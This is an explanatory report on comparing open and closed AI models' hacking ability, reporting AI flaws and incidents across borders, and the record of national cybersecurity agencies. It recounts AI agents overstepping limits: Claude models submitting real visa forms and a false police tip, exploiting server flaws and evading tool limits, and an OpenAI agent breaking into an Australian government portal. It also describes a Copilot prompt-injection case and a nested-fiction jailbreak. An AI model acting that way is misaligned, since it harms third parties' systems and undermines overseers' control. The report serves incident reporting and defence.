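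AISI then looked for an older closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag depended on the length of the task, which the headline figure does not show. On the short tasks, it matched a closed model released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when it came out. Its lag on long attacks was therefore more than seven months. CAISI's estimate of eight months covers general ability, so it does not contradict AISI's.

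The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Extra attempts help a lot if the model occasionally succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

The four-to-seven-month range reflects a single summer. AISI says it probably slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them. The range also covers only hacking, and it compares open models with released closed models, not unreleased ones. The open models AISI tested had not matched the large jump in ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

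Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview, the first model to do so. But it succeeded once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. Kimi K3's lag is therefore shorter for a government worried about any successful attack than for one worried about reliable attacks.

### Is CAISI a fair judge?

CAISI has a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of Chinese products. Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and its 2025 report on DeepSeek calls the center a key element in NIST's efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

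The clearest sign of this is what CAISI chooses to measure. Its assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking reports that, a month after release, the model had only a tenth as many downloads from the website Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age. That is useful market research but has little to do with whether the model is dangerous. The assessment also reports that the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English. A foreign government choosing a chatbot might well want to know this, but it might also want to know whether American models favour American positions, which the assessment doesn't test.

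An evaluator's wording can be less favorable than its data. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Its own table shows a rise from 36.7% to 50.5% on one hacking benchmark, though no change on the other. On one of the two mathematics tests, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1%, compared with 91.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

But CAISI published those numbers, so readers can judge the wording. It also published its methods in the DeepSeek report and in appendices to the GLM-5.2 assessment, and several of its benchmarks are public. It has reported findings that favour Chinese developers too, for example that GLM-5.2 appeared harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open models. But users can get around an open model's safeguards, as the same assessment warns, so this resistance matters more to honest users than to attackers.

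Other testers have confirmed some of these findings. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own tasks and also found them behind the leading closed models. According to a summary by Tabbit, a site that collects benchmark results, CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on hacking, as AISI did on its short tasks. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular reports that it ran its own copy of the model and found strong technical ability in areas such as reverse engineering and writing exploits.

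This is corroboration rather than full reproduction, because AISI and Irregular used different tasks. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat everything CAISI did, because some of its benchmarks are private and the American models in the Kimi K3 test had their safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot arrange. Someone with the Kimi K3 weights could check its 32% score on ExploitBench, but would need the American companies' cooperation to check the scores of the American models it was compared with.

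AISI's involvement makes the Kimi K3 results more credible, but AISI is a close partner of the United States and depends on American companies for access. Repeat tests by Singapore's institute or a university with no stake in the rivalry would be better evidence. Until then, other governments can reasonably rely on CAISI's individual scores while being more careful with its summaries and its choice of what to test.

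### Options for countries that do not build frontier models

A country without a frontier developer can ask a better-connected partner for help. AISI's agreement with Australia's institute includes sharing research findings, and in June 2026 Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI. Such arrangements need few resources, and a small institute can offer something in return, such as expertise in a language the larger one cannot test well.

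Partners can lose access together. If Washington keeps a model from AISI, Australia also loses whatever AISI would have learned from it. An agreement would be more useful if it specified what the partner will share and how quickly, including warnings the partner cannot publish. Even then, a developer or its government might attach conditions to access that prevent AISI from sharing what it finds.

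A government can also make testing a condition of selling a model in its country. The EU's large market gives it leverage, but a small country acting alone might get the model later or not at all. Several small countries could gain leverage by setting the same condition and accepting one another's test results, so that a developer had to pass only one test. Any government can also ask for test results before buying a model for its hospitals or tax office.

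Market rules protect the people who use a model, but they do much less for people who are attacked with it. If a country barred Anthropic from selling Mythos 5.1 there, a user elsewhere could still use the model to attack that country's networks.

Testing open-weight models at home is the option that depends least on anyone's permission. At the prices AISI used, ten runs on a range like The Last Ones would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 or $12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The staff who build the test and interpret its results cost more. A government that wants to run the model on its own machines also needs powerful hardware, since GLM-5.2's roughly 750 billion parameters take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each. Renting computers for a few weeks would be more realistic for many countries than buying them.

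Governments that test models at home can also study risks that a foreign institute has little reason to examine. Officials could build a copy of their own tax system or electricity control network and see how far a model gets into it. They would have to keep the copy off the internet, especially after what AISI's agents did in July. They could also test safeguards in local languages, where the joint exercises found weaknesses that English tests had missed.

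A government cannot learn what the newest closed models can do by testing open ones, but the time lag between the two makes partners' findings on closed models useful for planning. A government that learned in February 2026 what Opus 4.6 could do had about four months to strengthen its defences before anyone could download GLM-5.2, which had similar skills on short hacking tasks. A 40-day delay would have used up a third of that time. A government that relied only on its own tests of open models would have started strengthening its defences in June, when attackers could also download GLM-5.2.

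## How are AI weaknesses and incidents reported across borders?

When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, a warning can reach users around the world through a reporting system that engineers have built up since 1999. AI has only parts of such a system. Developers have no shared standard form for reporting a jailbreak, and no single office sends reports to every affected company. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, and the Australian public heard about it three months later.

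### How a software flaw gets reported

On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud in China, told the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a flaw in Log4j. Log4j is a free tool for recording events in Java programs, and much business software contained it. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text.

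Chen reported the flaw privately so that Apache could prepare a fix before attackers heard about it. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells whoever can fix the flaw, then publishes once a fix exists or a deadline passes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, normally allows 90 days. Without a deadline, a company might leave an embarrassing flaw unfixed for years. The Log4j flaw became public after 15 days, at about the same time as Apache released a fix.

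The flaw also has a number, CVE-2021-44228, in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue in which each record describes one flaw and lists the affected products and versions. The number lets a hospital in Canada and a software supplier in India be sure they are discussing the same problem. National response teams, which warn organisations about cyber threats and help them recover, use CVE numbers in their alerts. On 22 December, cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued joint advice on Log4j.

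Chinese media reported that China's industry ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about a software flaw. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of software and network equipment to report flaws in their own products to the ministry within two days. A government that learns of a flaw early can protect its own networks, but it can also use the flaw to attack other networks.

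### Who runs and pays for CVE

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has managed the catalogue since 1999. The US cybersecurity agency CISA pays for it. By mid-2025, more than 450 software companies, response teams and other organisations in about 40 countries could also assign numbers to flaws within their own areas. The catalogue gained about 40,000 records in 2024.

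On 15 April 2025 a letter leaked in which MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that its federal contract to run the programme would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment, and numbering never stopped. If the programme had closed, existing records would have stayed available, but companies and response teams would soon have had no common names for new flaws, which would have slowed the matching of one country's warnings to another's.

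Some of the CVE programme's board members quickly announced a non-profit foundation to take it over, and in May 2025 the EU's cybersecurity agency opened a vulnerability database that it had already been building. The European database has its own numbers but links them to CVE numbers, so it is a useful backup but not a full replacement. The CVE programme had participants in some 40 countries but still depended on one agency's contract.

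### Where AI fits badly

Some AI flaws fit the CVE system well. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, which describes a flaw in 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work emails and files. The security firm Aim Security had found that an attacker could email hidden instructions to a user. When the user later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could pick up the email, follow the instructions and send internal data to the attacker. Although this was prompt injection, it fit the CVE system because it affected one product from one company. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

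Jailbreaks are harder to catalogue because they often work on several companies' models. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, a response team at Carnegie Mellon University, published a warning about two of them. In one, the user asked a chatbot to imagine a fictional scene, then a second scene inside the first where the safety rules did not apply. Variants worked on chatbots from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Unlike the users of Log4j, these companies had no faulty code in common, so each had to find its own fix.

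Version numbers are also less useful, because a company can change a closed model, or the filters around it, without changing the name that customers see. A researcher may report a jailbreak on Monday in a system that has changed by Friday. The developer may also, by chance, fail to reproduce the attack. If a jailbreak works 30% of the time and the developer tries it five times, there is about a 17% chance (0.7^5) that every attempt will fail, even with no change to the safeguard. With 20 attempts, that chance falls below 0.1%.

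The usual publication deadline also suits AI weaknesses poorly. A researcher who publishes a software flaw after 90 days can tell users to install an update. A developer may have only a partial fix for a jailbreak, and users of an open-weight model who want harmful answers will not install one. In these cases, publishing the exact wording of the jailbreak helps attackers more than anyone else. But if everything stays secret, other developers with the same weakness do not learn to look for it. The Carnegie Mellon team compromised by describing the two methods in general terms.

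### A standard report for AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting the system for reporting software flaws to general-purpose AI. The three-part proposal covers security holes and other unwanted behaviour, such as leaks of personal data or discriminatory answers.

Researchers would fill in a standard report that identifies the system and version, describes what happened and when, explains which policy the behaviour broke, and gives enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. If a flaw appears only some of the time, the report would include statistical evidence of how often it appears. This would make a developer less likely to give up after failing to reproduce an attack in five tries.

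Developers would also run disclosure programmes that accept these reports and protect researchers who follow the rules. This protection matters because many companies' terms of service forbid the attacks that safety researchers need to try, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak risks losing the account used to find it, or even being sued. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every developer and public body that needed it.

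Adoption has been patchy. Companies have found it easiest to pay for reports on subjects they choose. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeated ChatGPT Agent's safeguards on biology. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which kept the method from criminals but also from OpenAI's competitors. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for software flaws, published standard terms that companies can use to promise not to take legal action against good-faith AI research.

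In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) advised developers to set up channels for outsiders to report AI agents that get out of control (*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, 2026). The agencies also want developers to work more with independent auditors (Johnson, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026). Neither recommendation is binding, and if each company has its own channel, anyone who finds a problem must still work out which companies to tell.

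The shared centre is the least developed part. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May 2026 meeting with more than 400 participants. Its areas for future work include information sharing and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for, so the US government was still working out these responsibilities in November 2026.

### Who must report an incident?

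Unlike flaw reports, which cover things that could go wrong, incident reports cover things that already have. Governments have begun to impose duties to report incidents.

The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk, have been enforceable since August 2026. Developers of these models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the EU AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

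The Commission's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A first report is due within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

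On 9 October 2026, the White House's new AI task force demanded that AI companies disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm. According to an Axios report summarised in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the task force considered this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Its statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

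It also came before companies had a process to use. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to build one at its first official meeting, on 15 October. The system is supposed to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, but it started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which ends on 12 February 2027.

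A day after that meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. In the reporting stage, companies should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

| Scheme | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Penalty |
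|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for a first report under the code of practice | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US demand of 9 October 2026 | All AI companies | US government, through a process still in design in mid-October | Immediately | None specified |
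| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents | Affected parties, the government and the public | No binding deadline | None |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. They have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

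### What counts as an incident

The voluntary American practices have the most useful definition of an incident. A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that get past its operator's limits on the task or weaken human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company notices any effect. A "near-miss" is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

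An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, while a control incident originates in an AI system. An agent that hacks another company's server without instructions causes both, while one that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident. If a criminal has hijacked the agent through prompt injection, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so they don't consider them the primary cause of a control incident. This makes sense because a company needs different repairs for an agent that followed an attacker's instructions than for one that acted without any.

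The EU threshold is much higher. An agent that submits a useless form on a government website probably hasn't caused a serious incident under the AI Act, even if it violated its instructions by going there. Officials who hear only about serious harm will miss the small failures that might have warned them of it. But requiring immediate notice of almost everything could overwhelm them with trivial reports. Johnson writes that many researchers at frontier AI companies think AI systems may have escaped from test environments hundreds or even thousands of times in the summer of 2026.

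*Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that cyber reporting duties should be tied to the public purposes they serve. A single deadline will serve either victims or researchers badly. Victims need a short warning within hours or days, even if the company does not yet know why the incident happened. Researchers who want to prevent the next incident need a full account, including near-misses, and can wait a few weeks for it.

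Companies also have reason to say little, because a candid report can show a prosecutor or plaintiff what they knew and when, as Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Australia has partly addressed this problem for cyber incidents. Organisations can volunteer information to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, and nobody can use it for regulatory purposes, according to the directorate's *Information security manual* (2026). A similar promise for AI incidents would encourage companies to report early, but regulators would then need another way to get evidence against careless companies.

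Even a legal duty to report incidents can take years to take effect. In 2022 the US Congress passed a law that would require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. Key details were still uncertain in late September 2026, according to Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*.

### Anthropic's visa applications and false police tip

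A small incident prompted the American demand. Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer explains that when the practice page failed to load, the model found and used the real form on the State Department's website. It submitted one incomplete visa application in May 2026 and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems. Anthropic told the department about the submissions on 8 October. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the episode prompted the task force's first "action".

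The next day the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026). It describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on their web tool. Some of the cases involved federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also said that the real-world impact was minimal and that these cases were much less severe than the hacking incidents it had reported in July and September.

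Anthropic withheld the organisations' names because they had asked it to and because it wanted to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding names is a sensible practice borrowed from coordinated disclosure. The names did not stay secret for long, because the State Department and the Philadelphia police confirmed their own cases.

In the Philadelphia case, a Claude model submitted a false tip on 18 July to a website where the public can send tips about unsolved murders, and it went to the spam folder (Wilson, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, 2026). Anthropic detected the submission in late September and told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026). The police criticised what they called a delay of about two months. They were notified 81 days after the submission.

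Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the incident. After finding the tip, Anthropic took roughly one to two weeks to tell the police. The EU code's deadlines start when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so even the 15-day limit, if it had applied here, would have shortened the delay by a day or two at most. The police couldn't have reported the incident either, because the tip looked like spam and only Anthropic had the records that showed where it came from.

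Better monitoring would therefore have helped more than a stricter deadline. Johnson reports on testimony to Congress by Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Painter said that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is so much data to go through. The October practices warn against relying on AI monitors alone. AISI began live monitoring only after its own incident in July.

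A duty to check the records of every test within, say, 14 days would address the delay by starting the reporting period sooner. It would require money and computing time, and some incidents would still be missed. Anthropic chose a less targeted precaution and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### OpenAI's agent in an Australian portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of the company's internal work. It broke into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers welfare and health payments, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files on the site, the Medicare Statistics Portal.

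Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach about three months later. Holmes's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* reports that he had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that the government was investigating whether the agent had breached other systems. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026) says Albanese called the delay in notifying Australia unacceptable.

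He had good reason to be annoyed. Non-public files on a statistics site may be harmless drafts or sensitive records, and the government needed to know which the agent had seen. It also needed to fix the flaw. If an agent looking for spending figures could get in, a criminal with a similar agent might too. For three months, the company whose agent had got in gave the portal's operators no warning.

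None of the reporting schemes above would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The EU duty is to report to European authorities. The American demand came later and gives the White House a warning, which it can share with Australia. Of the three, only the voluntary American practices include direct contact with affected parties. Australia belongs to the International Network and has an agreement with AISI, but these arrangements are between governments and place no duty on companies.

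Australia's cyber laws are also a poor fit. The duty to report a breach usually falls on the organisation that suffers it, because intruders are unlikely to report themselves. But the intruder in June was an agent belonging to a company that had a known address, kept detailed records and could easily contact the victim. Lawmakers could therefore require a developer to tell the owner of any outside system its agent has entered without permission, wherever the owner is.

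The developer may not know whom to contact. Even news reports differed on which agency the portal belonged to, with Holmes calling it a Department of Health website and TechSpot naming Services Australia. A company could send a copy of its notice to the country's national response team, which would know whom to contact and could check other government systems for signs of the same agent. The Australian Signals Directorate already receives such reports. This would require no new international body, but a developer would still need a reason to send bad news to a government that might criticise it publicly, as Albanese did.

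### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A weakness in cryptography is harder to report than a weakness in a website, because the whole world may use the same mathematical method. At the end of 2026, two sets of discoveries made the news in the same week. Experts could examine one set in public, while the other remained secret.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist future quantum computers, with results found by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. The attack's running time grows much more slowly than an exponential but faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a computer had checked the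 proofs.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, quickly published its finding that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main US standards for quantum-resistant encryption and digital signatures. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. On 3 December NIST said that it had also assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. A government with no access to Anthropic's model could have its own mathematicians check these findings using the papers.

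The secret findings concern cryptography in current use. Because of them, US officials that same week urged organisations to switch faster to quantum-resistant methods, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* reports that Britain's NCSC confirmed the findings were separate from Anthropic's work.

There is a strong case for this secrecy because banks, hospitals and governments can take years to replace their cryptography, and publishing an attack today could expose them long before they finish. Coordinated disclosure allows a delay for this reason, but the delay normally ends after weeks or months, and nobody has announced a deadline in this case.

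Secrecy also disadvantages countries outside the small group that knows the details. Attackers can copy encrypted messages now and read them later if they obtain a working method, so it helps to replace vulnerable encryption early. An intelligence agency that knows the weakness could use it to read other countries' messages, so foreign governments have some reason to wonder whether they have been told everything. They can follow the advice to switch faster, but without knowing which encryption methods are weak, they can't tell which of their systems to replace first.

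## What does the record of national cybersecurity agencies show?

National cybersecurity agencies have spent up to 35 years finding weaknesses in other people's technology and trying to get them fixed. Their clearest successes came when an agency could set a deadline and check who met it, or could do the protective work itself. There is much less evidence that their published advice, including on AI, works.

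### What each agency can order

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) opened in 2016 as part of GCHQ. It helps victims of attacks and advises everyone else, but it cannot fine companies or give them orders. Regulators such as Ofcom, which oversees telecoms, have those powers.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency created in 2018, can issue binding directives only to federal civilian agencies. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the directives exclude national security systems and certain systems run by the military and intelligence agencies. AFCEA reports that CISA encourages states and companies to follow the directives but cannot require them to.

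Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has belonged to the interior ministry since 1991. It sets minimum standards for federal bodies and can warn the public about a product by name. In March 2022 it warned against antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and German courts refused to block the warning. Since December 2025 it has also supervised about 29,500 organisations under Germany's version of an EU cybersecurity law, which allows fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

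France's ANSSI, founded in 2009, works under the prime minister's defence and security secretariat. Operators of vital services must follow state security rules, accept inspections and report incidents to ANSSI. Since 2023, software makers have had to tell the agency about significant flaws in their products. ANSSI can also have internet domains blocked if they threaten national security.

The EU's agency, ENISA, has no such powers. It connects national response teams, runs exercises and drafts certification schemes.

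| Agency | Whom it can give orders | Whom it can only advise | A measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC (UK) | Nobody | Companies, public bodies and citizens | Fake UK government websites stayed up for 10 hours instead of 42 |
| CISA (US) | Federal civilian agencies | States, companies and the public | Federal agencies met more patching deadlines than other organisations |
| BSI (Germany) | Federal bodies and supervised organisations | Other companies and the public | 37% of Microsoft Exchange email servers remained severely vulnerable in 2024 despite its warnings |
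| ANSSI (France) | Vital operators and, in some cases, software and network companies | Other organisations | Cyberattacks did not disrupt the events of the 2024 Olympics |
| ENISA (EU) | Nobody | EU bodies and member states | First certification scheme adopted in 2024 |

### Did CISA's deadlines speed up patching?

In November 2021 CISA began publishing a list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), and its directive *BOD 22-01* ordered federal agencies to fix the listed flaws, typically within two or three weeks. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley explain in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000, What Does That Mean* that CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, attackers are exploiting it and a fix or other effective mitigation exists. Attackers use only a small minority of known flaws, so organisations can use the list to decide which flaws to fix first.

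Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, analysed the security company Bitsight's internet scans of more than a million organisations. Organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws listed in the catalogue and 621 days to fix unlisted ones.

That comparison overstates the list's effect. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in the sample were critical, compared with 30% of the others, and organisations fix critical flaws sooner anyway. They fixed listed flaws about 3.5 times as fast as others overall, but 2.6 times as fast among critical flaws and at almost the same speed among medium-severity ones. Active attacks also attract news coverage, which might have led organisations to fix these flaws faster even without a list.

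A better test compares federal agencies with other organisations that had the same flaws, because only the agencies had to meet CISA's deadlines. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies met it 53.6% of the time and other organisations 34.2%. Across all deadlines, agencies fixed 63% more listed flaws on time than other organisations did, an average difference of about 15 percentage points.

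CISA's own figures from 2023 also suggest that orders help. The share of listed flaws that stayed open for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies, and by 31% at state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service but were under no order. The groups differ in other ways, so the directive may not explain the whole gap.

CISA achieved this without fines. The 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) points to automatic reporting of open flaws to a central dashboard as an explanation. An agency that cannot report automatically must file by hand every two weeks. Officials therefore cannot hide a neglected system by failing to look for flaws in it.

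Patching has recently got worse across a broader group of organisations. CyberScoop reports that more than 13,000 organisations studied by Verizon fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. But CIS's *Security Stagflation* notes that the median organisation also faced roughly 50% more critical flaws. An organisation that fixed 38 out of 100 flaws one year and 26% of 150 the next would have fixed 39, about the same number. This rough calculation suggests that the share fell because organisations had more flaws to fix and no more capacity to fix them.

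The list also does little to make software companies write fixes sooner. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed* (2026) compared the date each flaw was patched with the date of the first recorded evidence of exploitation, which was usually the date a catalogue listed the flaw. For most flaws (307 of 455), the patch came first, by a median of about six months, so listing them could only encourage people to install a fix that already existed.

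On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced its deadlines for fixing flaws. Agencies now consider whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is on the list, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack and how much control the attacker would gain. If a flaw meets all four criteria, agencies must fix it within three days and check for intruders, according to CyberScoop. Some low-risk flaws no longer have a fixed deadline. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies have 180 days to meet the new timetable. That gives them until 7 December 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

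In January 2024, attackers also broke into one of CISA's own systems through flaws in Ivanti's remote-access software, about two weeks after CISA had added Ivanti flaws to its list.

### What Britain's automated services achieved

The NCSC's Active Cyber Defence programme protects people even if they never read its advice. Its takedown service finds malicious websites and asks the host or owner to remove them (NCSC, *Active Cyber Defence*). Another service, Protective DNS, stops computers in public bodies from connecting to internet addresses the NCSC knows are malicious.

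The NCSC's first results, published in 2018, are especially useful because they include figures from before the programme. Websites posing as the British government stayed up for a median of 42 hours in 2016 and 10 hours a year later. Between June 2016 and November 2017, the share of the world's phishing sites hosted in the UK fell from 5.3% to 3.1%. Some criminals may have moved to foreign hosts, whose sites British victims can still open, so the fall in hosting probably overstates the benefit to the public.

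The service has since grown. *A Decade of Proactive Protection*, by Netcraft, the company that carries out the takedowns, reports 1.2 million takedowns in the past year, with more than half of phishing addresses removed within an hour. Speed matters because criminals can use a phishing site only while victims can reach it.

Other published figures measure activity. According to HSToday, the NCSC's Early Warning service had 13,178 member organisations in 2025 and sent them 316,343 alerts, or about 24 each, but an alert helps only if someone acts on it. Counts of blocked connections have a similar weakness because one infected computer can try the same address thousands of times.

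Serious attacks have continued to rise. The NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week*. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the services, so the rise does not prove that they failed. The services are also better suited to stopping mass fraud than to stopping spies. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that about three quarters of incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 had suspected links to states.

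Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at the defence think tank RUSI, said the NCSC was doing what it could within a "limited mandate". In February 2026, he and Jamie MacColl called for a more interventionist approach, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government must get its hands dirty on security, report says* (2026).

### What auditors found in government systems

Government departments often neglect their own experts' advice. In January 2025 the UK's National Audit Office reported that independent assessments of 58 critical government IT systems had found significant gaps in their defences. Departments were also running at least 228 outdated systems, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were. One in three cybersecurity jobs was vacant or filled by a temporary worker. The NCSC had published good advice on many of these problems, but it could not fund departments or order them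 to hire staff.

Germany's federal audit office reached a similar conclusion in 2025, even though BSI's minimum standards bind federal bodies. Fewer than one in ten of the government's data centres met the standard for critical services. BSI could set security standards for data centres, but ministries had to pay for the work needed to meet them.

BSI's warnings to companies have also had limited effect. From 2021, it repeatedly warned about flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email server. In March 2024, it found that at least 37% of the about 45,000 Exchange servers in Germany reachable from the internet were still severely vulnerable. Some owners had failed to install updates, while others ran versions that Microsoft no longer supported.

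ANSSI's work on the 2024 Paris Olympics is a more encouraging example. The agency spent years preparing the organisers and their suppliers. Between May and September it recorded 548 cyber events affecting organisations linked to the Games, including 83 successful attacks, but none disrupted the competitions or ceremonies. ANSSI had extra resources and knew the date and likely targets well in advance, advantages that an agency protecting a whole economy every day does not have.

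ENISA's record shows the limits of coordination. In 2022 the European Court of Auditors found that EU institutions were not prepared well enough for the threats they faced, and that ENISA and the EU's own response team had not given them all the support they needed. ENISA has also struggled to finish technical work when member states disagree politically. The European Commission asked for a certification scheme for cloud services in 2019, and at the end of 2025 governments were still arguing about whether it should favour European providers.

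### The cuts at CISA

CISA had about 3,300 staff at the start of 2025. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 had resigned or lost their jobs by August 2026. Industry leaders and state and local officials told a senator that the agency had become less responsive. CISA also stopped funding a centre that shared threat warnings among state and local governments.

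One CISA programme had depended heavily on a single employee, David Stern, who led its effort to warn organisations that criminals were about to lock or steal their data. In December 2025 the Department of Homeland Security told him to take a job in Boston at another agency or quit, and he quit, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The programme had sent more than 4,300 warnings since late 2022 and potentially prevented an estimated $9 billion in damage, according to DeGrazia in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You*. That estimate, about $2 million per warning, assumes a great deal about what would have happened without the warnings, but the programme would have been cheap even if it had prevented only a tenth as much damage.

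The government has since tried to rebuild CISA while proposing further cuts. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in June that he wanted to recruit about 600 people, MeriTalk reports. About 250 prospective employees were waiting for security clearance in September, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). But the president's 2027 budget proposal would take another $700 million from the agency and could require 900 more layoffs, according to *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026).

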